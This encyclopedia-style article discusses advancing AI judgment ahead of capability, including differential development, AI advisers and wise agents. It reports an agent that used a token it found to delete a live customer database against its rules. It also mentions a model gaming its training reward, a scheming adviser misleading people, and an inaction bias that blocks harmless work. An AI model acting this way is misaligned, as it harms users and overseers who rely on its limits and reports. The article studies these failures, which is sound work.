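# Advancing AI judgment and foresight ahead of raw capability

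## What judgment, foresight and recklessness mean in AI systems

Advancing AI judgment ahead of raw capability is a strategy in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Supporters of the strategy want AI systems to become good at predicting and weighing the consequences of actions before they can do very powerful things, and some would hold back dangerous skills until then. Supporters worry about an AI that seeks no power and intends no harm, yet does catastrophic damage while carrying out a task it was given.

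A small instance occurred on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, had an AI agent working on a routine job. An agent is a language model that can use tools to search files, run commands and contact other services. This one was Cursor, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where programmers can try changes before customers use them. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a block of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion required an access token (a digital key), which the agent found in an unrelated file. The storage held the live customer database, which the agent deleted in nine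 seconds.

The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant (2026) in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, and rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records until Railway recovered the data. Weaknesses outside the agent also contributed. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Railway published a few days later, that the token gave access to the whole account, far more than the job required. Anyone who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent took deleted it immediately. Still, nobody had asked for a deletion, and PocketOS had tried to prevent one. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible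 commands unless a user explicitly requested them.

Crane afterwards asked the agent for an explanation. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reproduces part of the reply, in which the agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and admitted that it had not read Railway's documentation. Live Science cautions against treating such a reply as a diagnosis, because a language model produces it from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far, and an angry user asking for a confession is likely to get one. The command, the token and the broken rule are much firmer evidence than the reply.

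Agents in late 2026 work on live commercial systems, find and use credentials without help, and take many steps between human instructions. Non-programmers also trust them with their files. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a year of lecture notes and a current syllabus, later recovered from a Dropbox copy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

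### The terms

*Raw capability* is the ability to complete tasks and change the world, regardless of side effects. The PocketOS agent showed a good deal of it when it recognized a token, worked out how to use it on a service outside its assignment, and wrote a command that ran the first time. A weaker model might well have stopped at the credential problem and done no damage. Crane stressed that his company was already running the best model the industry sells, so by his account he could not have switched to a better one.

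*Foresight* is the ability to predict what an action or event will lead to, including effects nobody asked about. Those effects matter most here, because the job concerned a credential in a test environment and nobody had asked what would happen to the live database. Abdelwahab writes that agents have "no real sense of blast radius", an engineers' phrase for how much else fails when one thing breaks. A person knows that "staging" and "production" (the live version) are very different, even where the software treats them alike, but an agent often has no model of that difference or has a wrong one.

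*Judgment* combines foresight with weighing consequences well, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and choosing accordingly. An agent with mediocre foresight can still show decent judgment if it recognizes when it does not know what a command will do and finds out before running it.

*Restraint* is the disposition to hold back from an action one expects to be harmful or forbidden. It can work with very little foresight. To obey the PocketOS rule, the agent only had to recognize that deleting storage is destructive and that nobody had asked for it. It did not have to predict what would happen to car rental customers.

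A *reckless agent* is an AI that does serious damage while pursuing a task, without seeking power or intending harm. The term includes an agent that never saw the risk, whereas criminal law generally reserves "reckless" for people who know of a risk and take it anyway. It excludes an AI that deceives its makers or gathers power for its own ends, which is a more familiar worry. A reckless agent has no hidden motives, so a search for them would not catch it.

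### How a choice goes wrong

A simple rule separates these ideas. Suppose an agent gives every available action *a* a score and takes the action with the highest one:

$$\text{score}(a) = E[V(a)] - w \cdot E[H(a)]$$

*V* is the value of getting the task done, *H* is the harm the action causes, and *E* marks an expected value, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's own estimates of their probabilities. The number *w* is the weight the agent gives to harm, where 1 counts harm in full and 0 ignores it. The rule describes a pattern of choices, and a language model need not perform this calculation for its choices to fit it. The rule is useful because it separates foresight, which is the accuracy of the probabilities, from restraint, which is *w*. Raw capability determines which actions are available and how large *V* and *H* can get.

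An agent might have two ways to repair a fault. A quick fix is worth 10 and has a 5% chance of causing damage worth 400. A careful fix is worth 8, because it takes longer, and has a 0.1% chance of causing the same damage.

| Agent | Quick fix | Careful fix | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates both risks correctly, weighs harm fully | 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10 | 8 − 0.001 × 400 = 7.6 | Careful |
| Poor foresight: puts the 5% risk at 0.1% | 10 − 0.001 × 400 = 9.6 | 7.6 | Quick |
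| Weak restraint: gives harm no weight | 10 | 8 | Quick |

The two faulty agents look the same to an observer, since both choose the quick fix and sooner or later wreck the database, but they need different remedies. Better predictions don't help the agent that gives harm no weight, because its score for the quick fix stays at 10 whatever probability of harm it predicts. The agent with poor foresight believes that both fixes carry the same tiny risk, so raising *w* lowers both scores equally and leaves the quick fix 2 points ahead. It is therefore useful to know which fault lies behind real incidents, and Anthropic's reports of reckless actions by its own models offer some evidence.

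An agent with one moderate fault can still choose the careful fix, but two moderate faults together can lead it to choose the quick one. An agent that weighs harm fully will choose the careful fix as long as it estimates the risk of the quick one at more than 0.6%, so it can underestimate the true 5% risk by a factor of eight and still choose well. An agent with accurate estimates needs to give harm only a little more than a tenth of its proper weight. If an agent estimates the risk at 1% and also gives harm a weight of 0.3, the quick fix scores 8.8 against about 7.9 for the careful one, so the agent chooses the quick fix. Either error alone would have left it with the careful fix. A developer who tested foresight and restraint separately could therefore release a reckless agent that had passed both tests.

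An agent that knows the limits of its knowledge has another option. Suppose it can give up 1 point to check whether this is one of the 5% of cases in which the quick fix does damage. It then uses the quick fix when that is safe and the careful fix otherwise. This plan scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7.6 − 1, or about 8.9, compared with 7.6 for the careful fix alone, so a sound agent would check. The overconfident agent would not, because it expects the check to lose a point and prevent almost no damage. Poor foresight therefore hides the risk from the agent and removes its reason to look for one.

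If the overconfident agent is given more raw capability, so that it works on systems where the damage would come to 40,000 instead of 400, it still sees equal risks on both sides and takes the quick fix. The true score of that choice falls from −10 to −1,990. The argument for improving judgment first is that added capability can make an agent's mistakes this much more harmful even when its aims are unchanged and its foresight is no worse.

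### Differential development

The argument that the order of technological development matters is older than today's AI. *Differential development* means changing the order in which technologies arrive, or their relative speed, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on the ways humanity might destroy itself or its prospects.

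Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, someone will probably develop it, and no ban will stop everyone. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, but with machines that copy themselves and spread through the natural environment, a single breach could end humanity. He argued that people can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, defenses should be in place before many independent powers can attack, since a capability that many hold is extremely hard to contain. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explicitly states the principle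 in terms of relative speed, in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum text *Differential technological development*.

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to knowledge. They used the term "differential intellectual progress", which for AI meant that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) broadened it to the wisdom of whole societies, including philosophy, social science, institutions for cooperation and better forecasting. The essay treats it as widely agreed that a richer world tends to be more reflective, and considers whether the world gains more wisdom per unit of economic growth when growth is fast or slow. If medieval people had raced to the verge of general AI, it argues,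 they would have improved their beliefs and institutions along the way but missed the centuries of learning that a slower path provided. The essay also describes an early version of a difficulty that recurs with AI. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets might help governments react sensibly to new technology, but they would also indirectly speed up its development.

The claim is about relative speed and order, which people easily confuse with total speed. If a dangerous skill is three years away and the judgment to use it safely is four years away, the world will spend a year exposed to the skill without that judgment. Halving the pace of all development would move the dates to six and eight years, which keeps the order the same and doubles the exposure to two years. Differential development would instead reverse the order, for example by bringing judgment forward to year two or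 delaying the skill until year five.

The case for slowing down in general is separate from the case for differential development, and one can favor either or both. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a risky technology, focuses on the value of learning whether the technology is harmful, but an extension also treats delay as time to mitigate the harm. In the extension, a harmful technology can become beneficial at some rate, which is the same or lower once the technology operates at large scale. Delay for mitigation helps when laws, institutions or safety research keep advancing while the technology is held back. If they slow down too, the benefit shrinks or disappears.

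Acting on the principle requires anticipating what a technology will do and speeding up or delaying its arrival. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) find that both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology is already spreading. They suggest the principle as a guide for research funders and regulators.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who broadly sympathizes with the aim, is less sure in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that protective technologies form a clear category. He found that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective, and that each side thinks its answer obvious. A missile shield defends a country but also makes it safer for that country to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might give companies and governments a way to control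 them. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who has it and denies it to others. The most awkward example is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intellect, which Bostrom's founding paper lists among the technologies especially worth having early because they would reduce many other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective, although he has come to find it plausible that such AI may prove essential to protection. He recommends that independent people regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work still counts as protective.

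Nielsen also thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans. People are right to have locks even though a lock will not stop a determined burglar. He also argues that markets handle some dangers better than others. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft because the danger to customers was immediate and obvious. Markets do worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product. The PocketOS incident resembled the Comet crashes in that it produced an angry customer and headlines, and within days Railway had added a 48-hour delay to every deletion. That response is mildly reassuring about lost databases, but we can infer little from it about an accident whose victims are third parties, or one too large to allow a second attempt.

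### Four proposals and the main objection

Differential development has led to four main proposals for AI. The first is to build better advisers, which help people and institutions understand their situation and predict the results of their decisions. The second is to make agents wiser, so that one in the position of Crane's would see the danger, or at least stop and ask. The third, a more cautious design, uses predictors that have no goals of their own and do not act, but only estimate the consequences of an action, including one that another AI is about to take. The fourth is *gating*, which means withholding a skill, a tool or a degree of autonomy until a stated condition is met, such as a demonstrated level of judgment.

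The main objection is that better foresight is just more capability. Earlier efforts to advance one technology ahead of another dealt with separate things, such as a vaccine and a weapon, which different laboratories could choose whether to fund. Judgment and raw capability may be part of the same network and come from the same training. An agent that can predict that a command will destroy a database can also predict which access token will open it, and any plan, including a bad one, depends mostly on accurate prediction to succeed. If the two always improve together, developers can't advance judgment first. The proposals therefore depend on finding methods that improve judgment more than other abilities. They start at a disadvantage because training on answers that a computer can check automatically favors narrow skills over judgment.

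## The case for AI that helps people understand and predict

Better AI advisers would help the people around an agent like the one at PocketOS, without changing the agent itself. These include the founder who lets it work on his systems, the cloud company that decides what an access token can delete, and the laboratory that decides whether to release the model. With better advice, one of them might foresee the accident and change something in time to prevent it.

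Lukas Finnveden made a detailed case for such advisers in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, uses "epistemics" to mean how people work out what is true.

### Unforced errors

Finnveden argues that hardly any powerful people want AI to seize control or humanity to die out, and he strongly suspects that the rest could stop the few who might cause extinction on purpose. If a catastrophe happens anyway, the most likely reason is that people in charge underestimated the danger, which he calls an "unforced error". Decision-makers who saw the risks accurately would usually avoid them, so informing them better should prevent many catastrophes. Finnveden says that if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of an AI takeover, his own probability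 of one "would more than halve".

Finnveden adds in a footnote that races are a separate danger, because leaders who badly fear losing to a rival might accept a known risk of takeover. He is fairly optimistic that even an international race would stop if everyone involved put the risk at 20% or more.

His examples are takeover and extinction, but the argument seems to fit a reckless agent at least as well, because in that case even the AI is not trying to cause the damage. It fits less well when the damage falls on people other than the deployer. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million from deploying an agent that has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, of which the company would pay a tenth. The expected damage is $200 million, but the company's share is only $20 million, so the company has an expected gain of $30 million while the world as a whole has an expected loss of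 $150 million. Even a perfect forecast would not give this company a financial reason to hold back. The forecast might help if it also reached regulators, insurers or the people at risk, which is one reason Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for forecasting and analysis tools, favors distributing such tools widely.

### Understanding and building

Finnveden wants AI to get better at understanding and predicting the world relative to its ability to build new technologies. He lists forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy under "understanding", and coding, AI research, biological research and making robots under "building". He sees four differences between the two groups.

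Builders typically get better feedback than policymakers and forecasters. A programmer can find out within seconds whether a program runs, while a government that signs a treaty may wait ten years for the results and never learn what would have happened without it. Builders can also use precise mathematical models more often. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, but no equation predicts how a parliament will react to an AI accident. Technology is also more modular, so a chemist can improve a battery without knowing much outside chemistry, whereas a forecast about a war has to combine military, economic and personal information of very uneven quality. And technology is usually less political. Few voters care how a battery test turns out, but many care about a forecast of a tax's effects, so the forecaster has to correct for political bias, including their own.

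Finnveden thinks feedback and precise models matter most, because they determine how a person or an AI can find answers. When tests are quick and reliable, people can try many ideas until one works, or train a neural network that nobody understands and see whether it performs well. Without such tests, the reasoning has to be good enough to trust before the result is known. Research on how to reason well without quick tests should therefore help a lot with understanding but only a little with building, since builders can usually run the test. This is his main reason for thinking developers could speed up understanding without speeding up building equally.

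He proposes two kinds of work. One is scalable oversight, a family of methods for checking AI work that people could not judge unaided. For example, the AI could break an argument into small steps, and people could check a sample of them. The other is direct practice on tasks that require understanding. AI systems could write questions about tomorrow's news, forecast the answers and score themselves the next day. For events a few months away, researchers could compare styles of reasoning to see which lead to accurate forecasts, then apply the lessons to longer-range questions whose answers would take too long to arrive.

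Finnveden says there are exceptions to all four differences. Forecasting is an obvious one, since predictions about the near future can be scored once the outcome is known, so an AI can practice on them much as it practices on code. Philosophy and long-range strategy fit his description of understanding much better, but progress in them is also the hardest to measure. He "suspect[s]", but is not confident, that tilting progress toward understanding is good. He worries that larger computing budgets or commercial investment will outweigh the efforts of people who care about safety. A footnote says that some work useful for forecasting, such as learning to train models on artificial data, might do more harm than good by hastening powerful AI.

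Finnveden's distinction is also hard to apply to reckless agents, because he divides abilities by subject and an agent needs foresight within every subject. Knowing that a deletion in a test environment will also delete the live database requires cloud engineering, which falls under building, while knowing that busy companies will give agents more access than the job requires falls under understanding. Progress on understanding, as he defines it, would therefore help the people who decide where agents work more than it would help the agents.

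### Aligned capabilities

A model may contain useful knowledge that its developers cannot access. Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only a list of predicted prices. He calls the knowledge and understanding that developers can use for their own goals *aligned capabilities*, and he wants these to be high compared with what the AI could use for its own goals. If they are low, an AI that seeks power could use abilities that its developers lack and do not know about.

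A reckless agent has no such goals, but the gap can still do damage. A model trained on many engineers' stories of lost data can probably explain why a token with access to a whole account is dangerous, but that knowledge protects no one if nobody asks, or if the model answers with whatever the user seems to want. Finnveden points out that training makes some abilities much easier to draw out than others. A developer can easily measure whether an AI has produced a powerful technology, but can hardly measure whether it has correctly forecast that releasing the technology will cause an irreversible catastrophe. Without special effort, people may be able to use an AI's full ability to develop the technology but only part of its ability to forecast the consequences.

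The idea partly answers the objection that better foresight is simply more capability, because people can learn more from a model that has gained no new skill. The answer is only partial because training a model on forecasting and strategy also teaches it new things. Finnveden expects such training both to teach the model and to draw out abilities it already has. On balance, he expects it to leave the model with fewer abilities that people cannot draw out, though he is not fully confident of this.

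### Why a small head start might matter

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up three groups of AI applications: tools that help people see and understand coming challenges, tools that help groups negotiate and verify agreements, and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as systems that detect new pandemics. They concede that market forces will produce most valuable applications fairly soon anyway, so a deliberate push may bring some forward by only weeks or months, and others perhaps by years. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective tool is ready before the danger it addresses.

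People also have to be using the protection by then. If a good adviser is ready one month before a dangerous skill but companies take a year to adopt the adviser, they will still be 11 months late. To speed up adoption, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest better interfaces, trusted brands and preparing key institutions to adopt these tools quickly. They also suggest collecting training data, designing ways to score performance and persuading companies to devote computing power to the tools. They think perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) should already be focusing on this work.

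*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) favors speeding up good tools over slowing down risky ones, because anyone can build a good tool without permission, while a delay usually requires many parties to agree. It acknowledges that some of these tools could also speed up AI in general, and proposes weighing that drawback against the benefit of having the tool earlier. An automated negotiator probably has little effect on the overall pace of AI progress, but automated research in one field may spill over into others.

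Forethought's *AI impacts on epistemics* (2026), by Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, makes a longer-term argument that good and bad reasoning both reinforce themselves, because people with better information and tools are better at recognizing what would further improve their reasoning. It gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of good reasoning building on itself, and cults that cut members off from doubting friends and relatives as an example of bad reasoning doing the same. AI adds more feedback loops, since what models write today becomes training data for later models, and the behavior of early systems shapes what users come to expect and pay for.

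Some forces counteract these loops. Spreading falsehoods has always taken effort and willing helpers, and people who discover they have been misled stop trusting the source and look for new ways to check. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar suspect that AI will weaken both constraints, because automated labor is cheap and AI changes people's surroundings much faster than people adapt. They conclude that society's reasoning could become much better or much worse than it has ever been, and that early choices about which tools to build could determine which happens. The evidence is mostly historical analogy, which supports the existence of the loops better than the claim that they will overpower the forces that correct them.

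### From a warning to a prevented accident

For advice to prevent a reckless-agent disaster, someone has to forecast the danger, the people in charge have to believe the forecast, and they have to change the deployment in a way that removes the danger. Write *f* for the chance that the adviser forecasts a given accident, *b* for the chance that people believe a correct forecast, and *c* for the chance that believers make an effective change. Then

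$$P(\text{prevented}) = f \cdot b \cdot c$$

If *f* is 0.8 and *b* and *c* are both 0.5, advice prevents 20% of accidents. A perfect forecaster would raise that to only 25%. With the same forecaster, increasing *b* and *c* to 0.7 would raise it to 39%. These numbers are invented, but improving the later steps helps more whenever they are the weak ones. Finnveden gives more space to improving AI's abilities, but he says that work on getting people to use AI's findings and trust them appropriately is no less important.

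*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of a way to predict a model's misbehavior before release. The researchers took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and used AI graders to count the misbehavior. They then compared the results with the newer models' behavior after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. When the rate of some misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Overall, predicted and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

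For GPT-5.4, however, the method's predictions across 20 kinds of misbehavior were on average no better than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

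An accident like the one at PocketOS would be harder to predict this way. The main tests covered ordinary chats and excluded OpenAI's coding agent, although a separate experiment with simulated tools gave promising results for agents. Any method that counts events in a sample is also likely to miss rare ones. An accident that happens once in 10 million conversations would turn up, on average, 0.13 times in a sample of 1.3 million. To predict a disaster with no precedent, an adviser has to reason from how the agent works and what it can access. Forethought's *Design sketches* acknowledges that many of the most important questions are of this kind, where past frequencies help least and current models often fail to detect that a question is beyond their ability.

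People seem quite ready to believe AI, which helps them only if they can tell good advice from bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the early conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation went along with the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who got no such feedback didn't trust the reliable assistant more, going along with it 38% of the time and with the unreliable one 48%.

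Outcomes provide very poor feedback on warnings about accidents. If a company heeds a warning, no accident happens, whether the warning was correct or false. If it ignores warnings, most of them will look wrong. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 deployments would cause a serious accident, and an adviser flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. For every 1,000 deployments, it issues 107 warnings, of which 8 are correct. Jones and colleagues found that trust in AI advisers started high and fell when people saw mistakes, so a company that ignored the warnings and watched the results would probably lose trust in the adviser long before a correct warning arrived.

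Finnveden proposes building trust before it is needed. If an adviser had a long public record on questions that do resolve, people would have some reason to believe it on questions that don't. He also thinks people will accept a method more readily before they know whose side its answers will favor. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan agency that has given the US Congress economic forecasts since the 1970s. However, the first adviser to win wide trust may not be the best, and Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden warn in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* that a poor one could keep its position by recommending itself.

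When many people trust the same adviser, they can all make the same mistake, even if the adviser is good. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites research showing that groups forecast worse when their members make similar errors, and notes that AI gives many people one authoritative source to consult privately. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of overlooking a flaw in a popular agent. If they judge independently, the chance that all five overlook it is about 0.03%. If they all rely on one adviser that overlooks 10% of flaws, each company is less likely to overlook the flaw, but the chance that all five do rises to 10%.

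Finnveden hoped that AI would be better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods, and in 2024 he could cite a test in which models seemed to be. Newer evidence is less encouraging. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. When allowed to lie, the models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants reported more trust in AI after it had argued for the conspiracy. Corrections afterwards reversed the effect, and arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes of mind. Both findings favor honest advice, but a correction is useful only if it comes before someone makes a decision based on the false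 belief.

A company that wants to sell AI agents has a motive to play down their dangers, and the same company may also train the AI adviser. The 2026 essay *Good AI epistemics as an offramp* expresses the hope that trustworthy advisers would warn society away from a runaway acceleration of AI progress, but notes that this conflict of interest might lead developers to train such concerns out of their models. Flattery could also prevent these warnings, because an adviser that tells users what they want to hear will rarely tell them to stop. Finnveden suggests a direct test in which one team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it can and researchers see whether the people it advises notice. If the people advised end up with terrible forecasts, he would assume that a scheming AI could mislead people too.

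**Changing the deployment.** People can trust an adviser without acting on its advice, so high ratings don't show that an adviser will change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to an AI, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. A warning that an agent can delete a company's records might have more effect, because a donation depends largely on what a person values.

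Whether an organization acts also depends on who has something to lose. *Design sketches* argues that a useful tool needs a particular person or group willing to stake their reputation on it. Someone who delays a profitable launch because of a forecast takes a visible loss, and if the delay works, they can't point to the accident it prevented. Organizations are much more likely to accept minor precautions than cancelled launches. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway was willing to delay all deletions by 48 hours, and it might have agreed to do so earlier if someone had described the danger convincingly.

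### What an advocate would have to show

The studies of forecasting, trust and action used different people and decisions, so they cannot show that advice prevents accidents. A convincing trial would follow real deployments from the warning to the outcome. Researchers could give some companies an adviser's assessment of their agents, leave others with their usual review, and record which permissions, tools or launch dates changed and how much damage followed. They could also ask experts who had not seen the companies' responses to judge the warnings, then check whether companies heeded sound warnings more often than unsound ones.

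If 1% of deployments end in a serious accident and advice prevents a fifth of them, such a trial would need about 35,000 deployments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could use far fewer by counting near misses, such as destructive commands that a backup or a delay made harmless, provided that near misses and serious accidents have the same causes.

Even a successful trial would be evidence only that AI advice is useful. Advocates of advancing advice ahead of raw capability would also have to show that the methods used to build a better adviser don't improve AI's coding or biology just as much. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model with equal computing power, one with those methods and one without, and comparing how much each improves at giving advice and at coding and biology.

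## The case for making AI agents themselves wiser

An adviser can only improve decisions that someone brings to it, and agents make most of their decisions alone. The PocketOS agent deleted the customer database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to ask for a forecast. Some researchers therefore want agents themselves to have good judgment.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues make this case in *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The group includes AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, and psychologists who study human wisdom. They argue that AI has become smart faster than it has become wise, and that its weakest point is *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking.

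### Problems that resist calculation

Johnson and colleagues write that "if we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," because every problem would come with a correct answer and the information needed to find it. People need wisdom for *intractable* problems, which calculation alone can't solve. Some are intractable because of the goals involved, as when two values share no common scale or an outcome would change what the person wants. In others, nobody can assign probabilities, because the possible outcomes can't be listed, the underlying process keeps changing, or the situation is far outside past experience. Still others have a best answer, but finding it would take more computing power than anyone has.

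The scoring rule introduced earlier, expected value minus weighted expected harm, needs a probability for every outcome and a common scale for value and harm. An intractable problem lacks one or the other. An agent that fills the gaps with guesses and picks the option with the highest score will look rigorous but may be badly wrong.

People cope by using what Johnson and colleagues call *object-level strategies*, which produce a candidate answer. Some are heuristics, rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst case" that use very little information. Others are stories built from causes and analogies, or formal procedures such as a doctor's risk score. A heuristic can beat an elaborate calculation in unfamiliar conditions because it is less likely to be fitted to chance patterns in old data. But even good strategies conflict, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do, so a wise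 person also needs *metacognitive strategies* to manage the others. These are ways to find the information a strategy needs, choose between strategies that disagree, and check that the result makes sense.

### Six skills in one task

Suppose a hospital tells an agent to free up space on a server that will be full by evening. The largest folder contains scans that nobody has opened for two years. This job would use all six metacognitive skills that Johnson and colleagues name.

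*Intellectual humility* means being aware of what one does and does not know. The agent would recognize that files nobody has opened may still be needed. *Scenario flexibility* means considering the different ways a situation could unfold. The scans might be duplicates, or the only copies, or evidence in a lawsuit that starts next year. *Context adaptability* means noticing what makes a situation like or unlike others. A folder untouched for two years is junk on many office servers, but a hospital may have to keep records for much longer.

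The other skills involve other people. *Perspective seeking* means drawing on several points of view, so the agent asks the radiology department and the records office about the folder. *Epistemic deference* means being willing to accept someone else's expertise. In Johnson and colleagues' example, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. Similarly, if the records officer wants the scans kept, the agent accepts that even though its own estimate favored deleting them. *Viewpoint balancing* means recognizing conflicting interests and taking them all into account. The IT department needs space tonight and patients need their scans preserved, so the agent copies the folder to cheaper storage and checks that the copies open before deleting the originals.

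The agent made up for its lack of foresight by noticing that it didn't know what the folder was for and finding someone who did. This works only if there is time to ask. If nobody at the records office answers before evening, the agent still has to choose between letting the server fill up and making a risky deletion.

### Why wiser agents might be safer

Johnson and colleagues expect wiser AI to first reduce ordinary failures, such as incompetent tax advice or a shoddy surgical robot. A system with well-calibrated confidence could concentrate on the most likely risks, and one that understood its own weaknesses could anticipate where it would fail.

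Johnson and colleagues also think wisdom could help with alignment, the effort to make an AI pursue the goals its users intend. Nobody can spell out everything a goal implies, and people fill the gaps with common sense. People also disagree about values, and an AI built around today's values could make them permanent. They would therefore rather give AI good strategies for reasoning than a fixed set of "right" values. One such strategy is a bias toward inaction, in which the agent does not act if the action risks harm according to any one of several human norms, even if those norms conflict.

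That restraint could easily become paralysis. Suppose an agent consults 10 norms, and each raises a false alarm over 5% of harmless actions. If the false alarms are independent, together the norms will block about 40% of harmless actions. Johnson and colleagues say that metacognition has to regulate the bias, because the agent must learn what the conflicting norms are and avoid overconfidence. Someone also has to decide which norms count and how much risk is enough to stop the agent. Those are value judgments, so the strategy reduces disagreement about values but doesn't eliminate it.

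Johnson and colleagues report no experiment of their own and don't compare how much damage agents do with and without these skills. They argue by analogy with people, and their main evidence is that people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good. This may not carry over to machines. They suggest that caring about others may benefit people who deal repeatedly with the same partners or have a reputation to protect. An agent that works on a stranger's database for one afternoon may have neither incentive.

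### Training more than an imitation

AI training typically rewards a model for its output, whatever reasoning produced it. Johnson and colleagues worry that such a model would often copy a wise person's decisions without being wise. Suppose the training examples show careful engineers who ask before deleting anything from a system labeled "production". A model could learn to ask only when it sees that word, get a perfect score in training, and then wipe a live system named "main-2" without asking.

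Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model first to choose the right strategy, such as recognizing when humility is appropriate, and then to carry that strategy out. Alternatively, developers could ask for both a strategy and an answer, and reward the model only when both are correct. An agent that said it would check the backup and then deleted the data without checking would get no reward. However, a model can also learn to recite good strategies. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations did not match their underlying reasoning, so the stated strategy could also be an imitation.

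They also suspect that evolution built much of human metacognition into the brain, in which case training alone may not be enough and AI systems may need a different design. One of their ideas is a checkpoint where the system pauses if its confidence falls below a threshold, then reconsiders or seeks outside verification. This would help an agent that has doubts, but not the overconfident agent described earlier, which is sure that its quick fix is safe. A checkpoint before every deletion, regardless of confidence, would catch that agent too, but would also cause many needless pauses.

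Leong is much more favorable to imitation in *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* (2024). He writes about advisers, but agents pose the same training problem. He compares four methods: imitating particular people whom the developer considers wise, training on human demonstrations and ratings of wisdom, working out the principles of wisdom and teaching those, and choosing from a fixed stock of wise sayings. He fears that a model trained hard to earn high ratings will work against its users, because wisdom is difficult to rate and flattery is easy to mistake for it. Imitation is easier to check because a developer can ask the person being imitated, if they are living, whether they would say the same thing, whereas finding out whether advice was wise may take years.

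Leong, who calls his assessments "hot-takes", disagrees with Johnson's group mostly about unfamiliar situations. He expects a model of a wise person to also learn how that person handles new problems. Johnson and colleagues expect that training on the person's outputs would often fail to capture the reasoning behind the decisions. Developers could test this by withholding the person's answers to a whole category of questions from training and checking whether the model can reproduce them.

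### Wisdom as stored experience

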